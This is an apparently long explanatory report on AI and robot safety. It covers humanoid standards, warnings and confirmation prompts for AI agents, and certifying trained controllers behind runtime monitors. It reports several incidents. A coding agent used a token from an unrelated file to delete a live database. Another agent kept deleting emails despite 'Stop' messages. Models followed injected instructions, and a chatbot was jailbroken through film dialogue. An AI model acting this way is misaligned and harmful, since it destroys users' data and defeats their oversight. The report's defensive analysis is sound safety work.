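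ISO 10218 doesn't apply in that kitchen. The standard's second part excludes household use, places open to the public, and the hazards of moving around on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). The first part now lists such exclusions in much more detail than before, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Yet most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments, which exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, was in theme parks, shops and other public venues, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, but its new edition was still awaiting publication in September 2026 (Le Fil Robotique, *Robots humanoïdes*, 2026).

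Steel fences are also impractical in living rooms. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) instead proposes a virtual cage, a safety zone in software that grows and shrinks as the robot and the people around it move. Sharif has an interest in the idea as a founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, but it does suit robots that have to work in open spaces. However, a virtual cage depends on sensing, so unlike a steel fence, it doesn't protect a child whom the cameras have missed.

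### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

After an emergency stop, brakes hold an ordinary robot arm's joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting their power can make it fall on someone nearby.

Such a fall can be much faster than the contact limits allow. When a rigid rod of height *h* topples from upright, its tip moves at √(3*gh*(1 − cos *θ*)) after tilting by an angle *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The tip of a 1.7-metre rod moves at nearly 4 metres per second at 45 degrees and about 7 when it hits the floor. A robot with bending knees falls differently, but both speeds are far above the 0.63 metres per second permitted in the collision example.

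Most machines can fail safe by stopping, but a safety system added to Digit, a humanoid robot from the American manufacturer Agility Robotics, created a new hazard. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller.

Agility responded by putting a safety controller inside the robot and adding a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

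A controlled stop makes a fall less likely, but the emergency stop loses some of its independence from the control system. On an ordinary machine, the button works even if the control software has failed completely. A balancing robot needs working sensors, motors and balance software to carry out a controlled stop, and a fault in one of them may be the reason someone pressed the button. Designers therefore have to show that these parts will keep working when the rest of the robot fails. A controlled stop can also take longer. If the robot needs two seconds to settle, a light curtain that could otherwise be 0.8 metres away has to be 3.2 metres away.

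Even with these changes, Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The same article says legged humanoids remain a bigger safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

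Kneeling is a sensible safe state because it leaves the robot less far to fall. However, the robot has to detect a person early enough to kneel, possibly while carrying a load. A light curtain reacts to anything that breaks its beams, but a trained detector, like the controller it is meant to restrain, may miss someone who looks unlike the people in its training data.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new standard would fill gaps in existing ones. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

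*ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates an earlier working draft to June 2025. A year later the text had become a committee draft under review by the committee's members. In September 2026 Le Fil Robotique reported that it still had no publication date. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so manufacturers will have to show that walking robots are safe without a finished standard to follow. Agility is helping to write the draft. It contributes experience, such as what it learned from Digit's falls, but it also gains influence over the rules for its own product.

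The draft applies only to workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, so it won't cover homes or theme parks. A second part, on how companies integrate the robots into particular applications, won't cover them either.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend that the robots move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. This limit reduces the force of a collision but not of a fall. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the industry ministry also announced plans for mandatory standards on humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety.

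### Safe movements and safe decisions

A robot can stay within every limit on speed and force, hit nobody, and still start a fire by setting a soft toy on a hot stove. Some researchers therefore distinguish action safety, which means avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, which means doing the right thing in the circumstances. They argue that existing safeguards largely provide action safety but do almost nothing to ensure decision safety.

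The claim about action safety is too optimistic. Robots that fall or hold knives pose problems of movement and force, and existing limits cover neither case well. Manufacturers also don't always use the safeguards that exist. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child hadn't moved his hand before the robot made its move. Nothing suggests that the chess move itself was wrong. A limit on the robot's force, or a sensor that stopped it when a hand was over the board, could have prevented the injury.

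The claim about decision safety is stronger, although factories did have a form of decision safety. Before an industrial robot started work, an engineer decided what it would pick up and where it would put it, and a fence kept out most unexpected people and objects. Nobody needed a safeguard to stop the robot putting a toy on a stove, because no engineer would have programmed it to. A general-purpose robot makes these choices itself while it works. Ordinary industrial robots have no person at the controls either, so this gap comes from having a trained model make the choices, rather than from the lack of an operator.

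Researchers have also paid more attention to robots' physical safety than to their decision-making. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrated on physical safety. But the two are connected. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decision-making (reported in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*).

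Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford proposed decision safety in *Science Robotics* in April 2026. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives their example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but harmful onto someone's hand. The robot's arm may move the same way both times, so a limit on speed or force can't distinguish the two. Alexander Robey, the paper's first author, says that in the past robots could often just shut down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

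Under the proposal, developers would write explicit safety rules into the model's instructions, add checks at several stages of the robot's software, and train the model on data about which actions are safe in which situations. For the toy and the stove, a rule might forbid putting anything flammable on a hot surface. One check could examine the plan before the robot moves, and another could use a heat sensor just before the robot lets go of the toy. The second check would catch a case where the plan looked harmless because the model had wrongly classified the stove as off.

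Written rules are probably the weakest safeguard, because a user can word a request so that the model breaks them. In one reported case, someone got a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. Several checks should protect people better than one, but only if they fail in different situations. Checks that rely on the same model and the same camera can all miss the same danger. At least one check should therefore be a runtime monitor, a simpler component that works separately from the model.

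A check also needs a safe response when it finds a problem. A robot that is about to pour boiling water on someone's hand should not cut the power to its arm, because it might drop the kettle. The safe response depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. For a robotaxi, it depends on where the car is and what is under it.

Designers can reduce some of these hazards without improving the robot's judgement. The first step in the hierarchy of protective measures is still to remove the hazard. For example, an induction hob heats metal pans but not soft toys, whether a person or a robot puts them there.

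## Do warnings and confirmation prompts work on an AI operator?

Not every kitchen has an induction hob. Where a hazard remains, designers fall back on a warning. If *n*, *u*, *b* and *a* are the probabilities that the reader notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the warning works with probability

*p* = *n* × *u* × *b* × *a*

If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the warning works only 41 percent of the time.

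People often don't read warnings because they have seen too many of them. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes this effect, called habituation, in which users who keep getting identical messages learn to dismiss them unread.

An AI operator can fail to heed a warning at any of several steps. It can notice the warning only if the data it receives includes it. A robot's camera may not resolve small print, and a program that sends commands straight to a server never receives the dialog box on the web page. Understanding the words is usually the easiest step for a language model. Believing them is harder, because the system has to judge whether the warning comes from someone entitled to give it. The warning also has to change what the system does, even though its developers trained it to finish tasks.

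### Who answers the confirmation prompt?

A confirmation prompt requires a second decision before a step that is hard to undo. A prompt such as "Delete 400 files?" works on people because they may realise they chose the wrong folder. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. A prompt adds much less when an agent makes both decisions, because whatever led the agent to choose the deletion will probably lead it to confirm.

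Many developers connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers tools, such as one that deletes records, and a host application runs the model and passes its requests to the server. Either can ask the user to confirm an action. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of both. They estimate that 90 percent of the destructive tools in the protocol's official registry have no confirmation on the server's side. Some server developers had assumed the host would ask, but 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits have no approval step by default. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications, about 61 percent of the pairs did not require a person to approve the action.

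Other tools do require confirmation, but let the model supply it by filling in a setting. In live runs, Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete an old note. With five of the host programs, the model filled in the confirmation itself. This did no harm because the user had asked for the deletion, but the confirmation provided no real check. Two other programs showed the user a dialog, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

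More prompts would help, but they would also add unnecessary interruptions. If every host asked for approval of each tool that its developer hadn't marked as safe, the share of pairs without approval would fall to 5.4 percent. But among tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from about 33 to 83 percent in the 25 applications. People would again have to read these prompts, and they habitually dismiss them.

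### A database deleted in nine seconds

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what happened on 24 April 2026 to his company, PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. A coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 (which newer models have since replaced), was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file and a single command. Nine seconds later, the live customer database was gone, and so were the backups, as far as Crane could tell. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

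The agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. The rule it later quoted concerned git, a program for managing versions of code, so the deletion fell outside its wording. A human engineer would hardly have taken that as permission to delete a database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and added that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model composed the explanation after the deletion.

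According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company had safeguards against accidental deletion, but only on its website, where people had to confirm a deletion and could undo it for 48 hours. The agent used Railway's API, where the deletion took effect immediately.

Crane says every Railway token had unlimited powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and the website didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the direct route. The delay should transfer to AI operators much better than the confirmation prompt, because it works even if the operator reads nothing, as long as someone notices the loss within two days.

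There was an earlier case in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes.

### Pop-ups and manipulative designs

Warnings use words, colours and interruptions to steer people away from harm. Dark patterns are website designs that use the same methods to steer people towards purchases or subscriptions they don't want. A good operator has to heed warnings without being manipulated by dark patterns.

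Two research groups have compared how people and AI agents respond to manipulative designs. For *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang built 600 web tasks, each with and without a manipulative design, and added 100 tasks from real websites. On the 600 built tasks, the designs misled six agents in 60 to 79 percent of attempts and people in 31 percent. Without the designs, the agents completed almost every task and never ended up with the result the designs push users toward.

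*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted manipulative designs into 55 real websites and gave shopping tasks to 29 people and five agents. People avoided 67.5 percent of the designs and the agents 62 to 68 percent, with no detectable overall difference. Results for particular designs depended partly on the agent's input. Two agents received only screenshots, while the other three also received elements from the page's code.

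| Design | Avoided by people (%) | Avoided by agents with page code (%) | Avoided by screenshot-only agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advert | 86 | 93–100 | 66 |
| Disguised advert | 60 | 45–69 | 84 |
| Preselected option | 44 | 13–37 | 19–24 |
| Confusing wording | 47 | 43–52 | 34–44 |
| Hidden information | 18 | 8–9 | 9–15 |

The pop-ups often had a faint close button that people and screenshot-only agents could miss, but the page code listed it like any other button. Agents that relied on the code were at a disadvantage with disguised adverts, because the software that picked out buttons from the code sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above the advert. It could also leave out a warning printed beside a control. The samples are small, though, and no individual agent showed a statistically significant difference from people on any single design.

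The two studies' results for humans agree almost exactly, so their disagreement is about the agents. The mix of designs can't fully explain it, because false claims of popularity misled most of the agents in *DECEPTICON* around 90 percent of the time, yet every agent in *SusBench* avoided more than 90 percent of them. The tasks may matter more. One *DECEPTICON* task was to choose the "best" air fryer, so an advert could influence the choice. *SusBench* tasks mostly specified what to buy, and many of the designs promoted unrequested extras. Agents may be fairly good at refusing irrelevant offers but bad at discounting dubious information relevant to their task.

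Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, the share of misled runs rose from 38 to 71 percent. But the share of successful runs also rose, from 16 to 27 percent, because far fewer runs failed for other reasons. The ratio of misled to successful runs rose only from 2.3 to 2.6. For the Qwen 2.5 models, this ratio fell from 3.3 in the smallest to 1.9 in the largest. Weaker models may have been misled less often because they got stuck before the trick could work on them.

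Warning the agents helped somewhat. When Cuvin and colleagues described the tricks in the agents' instructions, the tricks' success fell by 12 percent on average. Using a second model to point out the suspicious element on each page reduced it by 28.6 percent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) likewise found that an explicit safety warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, though the effect varied by model and type of risk.

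Human oversight can also help. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that it improved avoidance of dark patterns, although it narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load. They also found that agents often put finishing the task first even when they had recognised the manipulation. In such cases a warning fails because the agent doesn't act on it, despite having noticed and understood it.

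The agents in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact percentages are out of date. The effect of screenshots and page code may last longer, because it comes from the information the model receives.

### Do robot-controlling models recognise danger?

Many household hazards carry no label, so a home robot has to recognise them itself. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on this with ASIMOV-2.0, a set of scenarios based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals and on safety rules for robots. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.

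The best models of September 2025, since superseded, identified the type of injury in written scenarios 92 percent of the time on average, but judged the effect of an action correctly in at most 74 percent of cases. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a robot that has to react quickly may need a small, fast model on board.

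Another part of the test measured whether models followed safety instructions. A model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and then asked to point to the objects in a picture that it may lift. Other instructions concerned hot objects, the gripper's shape, or hazard labels such as those for corrosive substances. The models broke the instructions in 39 to 75 percent of cases.

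The models may not have ignored the rules, since a model can accept a weight limit and still misjudge a box's weight from its appearance. Pointing at a picture is also only a substitute for lifting, and a real robot could feel the load before it left the floor. If the designers add a sensor that stops the arm at 20 kilograms, enforcing the limit no longer depends on the model reading the rule or judging the weight correctly.

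After training on just 200 more examples, a robotics model had a lower violation rate than every other model tested. But Jindal and colleagues created those examples with the same procedure used for the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

### When text in the scene becomes a command

A driver who passes a billboard saying "Turn left now for burgers" knows that it isn't an order. A language model can mistake such text for an instruction, because its developer's instructions, its user's request and any text it comes across all reach it in one stream of words. Training teaches it to treat them differently, but not reliably. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes web-browsing agents as particularly exposed, because they constantly read pages written by strangers and often have access to the user's accounts.

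Yao and colleagues tested whether five low-cost models would follow instructions in text they read during a task. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the text contained an instruction to delete another. Four of the models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 for one model to 215 of 240 for another. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never deleted it in 240 runs. The weakness is therefore common in low-cost models but not inevitable. The experiment didn't include the most capable models, or robots reading signs through a camera.

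An AI operator that ignored all text in its surroundings would be safe from false commands, but it would also ignore the warning label on a bottle of acid. One compromise is to let such text make the operator more cautious but never give it permission. A sign could then stop a robot from entering a room but couldn't authorise it to unlock a door.

The compromise can also cause needless halts. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent with cautious instructions stopped work because a document contained a fake compliance warning, even though the notice was marked as unverified. On another task, an agent read the same notice and discounted it. A needless halt wastes time in office software, but it can be dangerous for a robot carrying a hot pan or a car on a motorway. It is safer to send important warnings through a channel that strangers can't write to, such as a signed digital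 message from the manufacturer.

### Does an AI read the whole manual every time?

The best argument for written safeguards is that an AI operator could read them far better than a person would. It can read a long manual in seconds before every job, and it has no reason to be bored the hundredth time.

The evidence partly supports the idea that warnings work on an AI operator. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine tasks in which a workplace rule forbade the requested action, such as sending an email outside the company. Without the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time. With the rule in view, they never took it in 189 runs, a much larger effect than most warning labels have on people. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6 percent.

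However, the rule has to remain in the text the model is processing. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job reaches that limit, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary. After one such summary, violations in Chen's experiment rose to 30 percent, so the rule now reduced the risk by only about a third. No model broke the rule when the summary kept it. The summaries were deliberately short, which made them more likely to omit the rule, and two of the models kept nearly all their rules. Adding the rule back after each summary reduced violations to zero again. Newer models have superseded several of those in the experiment.

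The same problem occurs in longer jobs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The paper also cites an experiment, mostly on smaller models, in which rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17 percent of the time.

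A rule almost identical to that one failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software summarised the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite four messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", until she ran to her computer.

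The PocketOS agent's remark about Railway's documentation suggests that an AI may not read a manual even when it can read all of it. Developers can fix this by including the relevant pages in the model's instructions for each job and adding them back whenever its context is summarized, which they can't do for a person who has thrown the manual away.

There is less evidence that AI operators don't tire of alarms. None of these experiments exposed a model to the hundreds of false alarms that staff in hospitals and control rooms face. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) reports that models follow instructions less well as a single run gets longer, but it tested only small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Starting a new run removes that kind of decline.

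Agents that keep notes between sessions can develop something closer to a human habit. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting a trivial file, and the user told it to go ahead. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never said. Without the note, the agent never acted unsafely in ten runs of a later, riskier task. A user who finds such a note can delete it, whereas a person may take months to unlearn the habit of clicking "OK" without reading.

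## Can a trained controller meet standards written for ordinary safety software?

A language model that follows a rule only while the rule is in its context isn't reliable enough to stop a saw blade. For jobs like that, engineers write and check the software under functional safety standards. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Aviation has similar rules, which are one reason flying is so safe. At the 2022 accident rate for jet airliners, which the National Academies cite, someone who flew once a day would experience a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years.

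These standards assume that people wrote the software line by line. A trained controller isn't written that way, and many of the required checks don't work on it.

### What the standards require

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that electronic parts fail at random, so engineers must show that the probability of failure stays below a permitted maximum. Software fails because of mistakes in the code, not wear. These mistakes are there from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The standards therefore regulate how engineers develop software, and they are stricter for more dangerous functions.

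To develop software for a saw's interlock, engineers start from the hazard, which is a blade that turns while someone can reach it. They write a safety requirement, such as "the blade must stop when the guard opens", divide the software into units, and specify what each unit must do before anyone writes the code. They then test in the opposite order, from single units to the assembled software and finally to the safety requirement. Engineers call this process the V-model because diagrams of it look like a V. They must be able to trace the code to a requirement and, through it, to a hazard.

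Reviewers also read the code, and testers measure how much of it their tests run. Suppose the software stops the blade if the guard is open or the motor is running too fast. One test with the guard open can run every line. A second test, with the guard closed and the motor at normal speed, covers the case where the blade keeps turning. Neither test would reveal a mistake in the speed check. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This example would need a third test, with the guard closed and the motor too fast.

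### Where a trained network does not fit

The first difficulty is writing the requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares requiring a car to detect all obstacles within 10 metres with requiring it to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres. Engineers can specify obstacle detection precisely and program it with laser or radar sensors, but they can't write a complete definition of a pedestrian. Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head would identify most people who are standing up, but not someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a parked car. The engineers would also have to define a leg and a torso.

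Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because they can't write a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. They collect labelled pictures instead. A specification would apply to every possible input, but a training set contains only its own examples. A network that labels all of them correctly may still fail to recognise other people on other streets.

A trained controller's design is also hard to trace. In ordinary code, an engineer can point to the lines that carry out a requirement. A network spreads that work over a very large number of weights, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them completely. A single network that does everything from the camera image to the steering command has no separate units to trace.

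Reviewers who inspect the network find only numbers. In 2021 KAN observed that designers of such systems could not satisfactorily explain a decision even afterwards. Researchers had already developed many tools for explaining what a network responds to, but *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) found that designers used them mainly to improve their networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

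Coverage testing is still possible, but it reveals little because a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture. A single test picture can therefore run nearly every line of the network's code. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but it is unclear how many dangerous mistakes a high score rules out.

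The last problem is how to treat failed tests. ISO 26262 treats every failure of a software unit as serious, because engineers can correct any known mistake in ordinary code. A trained network nearly always fails some tests. A detector that processes ten pictures a second and gets 99.9 percent of them right will make 36 mistakes an hour. Most may do no harm, because the next picture corrects them, but mistakes about the same person tend to recur from one picture to the next. The standard tolerates a very low failure rate in hardware. The detector also fails at some rate, but that rate is far higher and much harder to predict.

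### How many of the old methods still apply?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study from the University of Waterloo, identified 75 techniques in the software part of the standard and examined the 34 that apply to individual units. About 40 percent of the 34 made no sense for a trained component. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, since a network has no variable names of that kind. Techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing extreme inputs, carried over unchanged, and others needed adapting. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were for functions at the lower ASIL grades, so they helped least where a failure would be most dangerous.

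In the follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki covered 83 methods and distinguished two causes of the mismatch, the missing specification and the unreadable design. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| What the component lacks | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A complete specification | 50% | 52% |
| A design that people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

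Verification here means checking each stage of the design against the one before it, while testing means running the software. A network that recognises pedestrians usually lacks both a complete specification and a readable design, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods can apply to it.

These counts describe the 2011 edition of the standard, and newer documents now cover some of what was missing. They are also counts of methods rather than accidents, so losing half the methods does not make a product twice as dangerous. A complete specification does not make software safe either. Boeing's engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, and those rules were dangerous when a sensor failed.

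The Waterloo researchers recommended that carmakers use trained components only where engineers cannot fully specify a requirement, and that engineers write a partial specification even then. For example, it could include the facts that an object more than 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian and that a pedestrian who moves sideways in the picture is still a pedestrian. Developers can build such facts into the training, test the finished network against them and check its output while the car is driving.

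Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so its designers may not need to define "pedestrian." They still need that definition if the car can't avoid a collision and has to choose what to hit. Salay and colleagues also advised against using one network for everything from sensors to controls. Some robot developers have since used one network this way, which leaves fewer places to apply the older checks.

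### What the newer standards permit

SOTIF, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, includes a detector's mistakes in the safety analysis. Developers search for situations in which the product behaves dangerously, then improve it until the remaining risk is acceptable. A failed test no longer automatically disqualifies the software. But the method doesn't specify how to estimate the risk from situations nobody has found yet. The Waterloo researchers and Mohseni and colleagues identified further gaps in drafts and early versions of the standard. These texts set no requirements for developing the software itself, and they treated the trained model as a closed box whose performance developers should somehow improve.

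ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the development of AI in road vehicles and shifts attention from code to data. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), developers must check the quality and coverage of their training and test data and monitor the AI system in use. Weaknesses that appear on the road then become new safety requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

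The older standards still apply to the rest of the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a trained model that estimates a battery's remaining charge and to the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 to the ordinary electronics and code. SOTIF adds little here because the estimator has no complex sensors that could misread a street.

ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already worked out how good the trained component must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Even if a society accepts a certain number of deaths per billion kilometres, the number of pedestrians a camera system may miss also depends on how long each miss lasts, whether another sensor catches it and how often someone is in the way.

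Language models raise further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined what happens if a language model in a car delays a steering command, and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF incomplete. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a model pursues what people actually want.

The main document for machines in general is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes by whether developers can apply the existing safety standards fully, partly or not at all. It also sorts uses into levels from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to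 D, where the AI can't affect the safety function.

TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides from when TR 5469 was still a draft, lists questions that developers have to settle for each network, including what counts as a correct output and when verification is complete. The definition of a correct output matters because a detector that misses a person in every tenth picture looks poor if testers score single pictures but may look excellent if they score whole sequences. A successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. TS 22440 was still a draft in October 2026.

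The National Academies' 2025 report sets out a research agenda but gives no method for certifying a controller that will eventually meet situations outside its training data.

### Keeping the learned part out of the safety function

Engineers can avoid much of the certification problem by not relying on the trained component for safety. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system like this for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, trained models predict how it will spread over the next few moments so that the staff can act early. A separate conventional system shuts everything down if the concentration reaches about 4 percent in air, the level at which hydrogen can burn. This arrangement is use level D in TR 5469. A bad forecast may cause an unnecessary intervention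 or give the staff false confidence, but it can't disable the shutdown. The models have so far worked only on data from an experimental channel, not a ship.

When AI operates the machine instead of a person, engineers can put a runtime monitor between the controller and the motors. The monitor is a simple conventional program that checks each command and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

Consider a driverless warehouse truck with a learned controller that chooses its speed. A laser scanner measures the clear distance *d* ahead. The truck needs *t* seconds before its brakes act, then slows at a rate *a*, and must stop with a margin *m* to spare. Its stopping distance at speed *v* is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, as for a car. The monitor sets this equal to *d* − *m* and solves for the highest safe speed:

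*v*(max) = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *m*)) − *at*

If the brakes take half a second to act, the truck then slows by 2 metres per second every second, and the margin is half a metre, the speed limit with 3 metres of clear floor is about 2.3 metres per second. If the controller requests 3 metres per second, the monitor sends 2.3 to the motors. With 6 metres clear, the limit is about 3.8, so the same request passes unchanged. With half a metre or less, the truck must stop.

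Engineers can develop this monitor entirely under the older standards. They can write its requirement in one sentence, review its few lines of code and test every condition. The proof that the truck stops in time doesn't depend on how the controller sets the truck's speed, so it holds even if the trained controller drives badly.

The proof depends on its physical assumptions. The formula treats the obstacle as stationary. If a person 3 metres away is walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second, the safe speed drops from 2.3 to about 1.1 metres per second. An oily floor lengthens the braking distance and lowers the limit further. If engineers always allow for both conditions, the truck will be safe but slow, and a warehouse manager may want to relax the settings.

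The monitor also covers only the hazard it was built for. It prevents the truck from running into people, but not from stacking a pallet so badly that it falls on someone later. TR 5469 also suggests using a conventional backup that takes over from the AI, or several AI systems whose outputs the product compares. A backup helps most when a simple safe action exists, such as stopping.

### What if the monitor relies on learned perception too?

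The warehouse scanner needs no training because it measures how long laser light takes to return from the nearest surface, whatever the surface is. But Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that conventional controllers may not handle images reliably. If safety depends on recognising something in an image, the monitor may itself need a trained network, which the engineers would then have to certify.

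How much this matters depends on what the monitor has to recognise. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg in time to stop but kept changing its label for her. A monitor that slowed the car for any large object moving into its path wouldn't have needed to classify her, but it would also raise more false alarms, from things like steam and plastic bags.

The closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered are a harder case. A monitor that measured only the distance to obstacles could have let the cars through where the road beyond the cones was clear. To keep them out, it would have had to recognise that the cones and signs closed the lane, which the driving software failed to do.

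A network can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that the car slows down when the estimate is high. Mohseni and colleagues describe one method that runs the same network 128 times with random changes and compares the answers, but this takes computing time that a moving car may not have. Uncertainty estimates would still miss mistakes that the network makes confidently. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor that checks a trained component against formal rules and records violations so that developers can improve the model. This approach suits properties that engineers can state formally, but "the lane is closed" is about as hard to define formally as "pedestrian".

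Two separately trained networks can check each other. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as darkness or unusual clothing, both miss about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Training the networks on different data reduces these shared misses, and using a different kind of sensor for each probably reduces them more.

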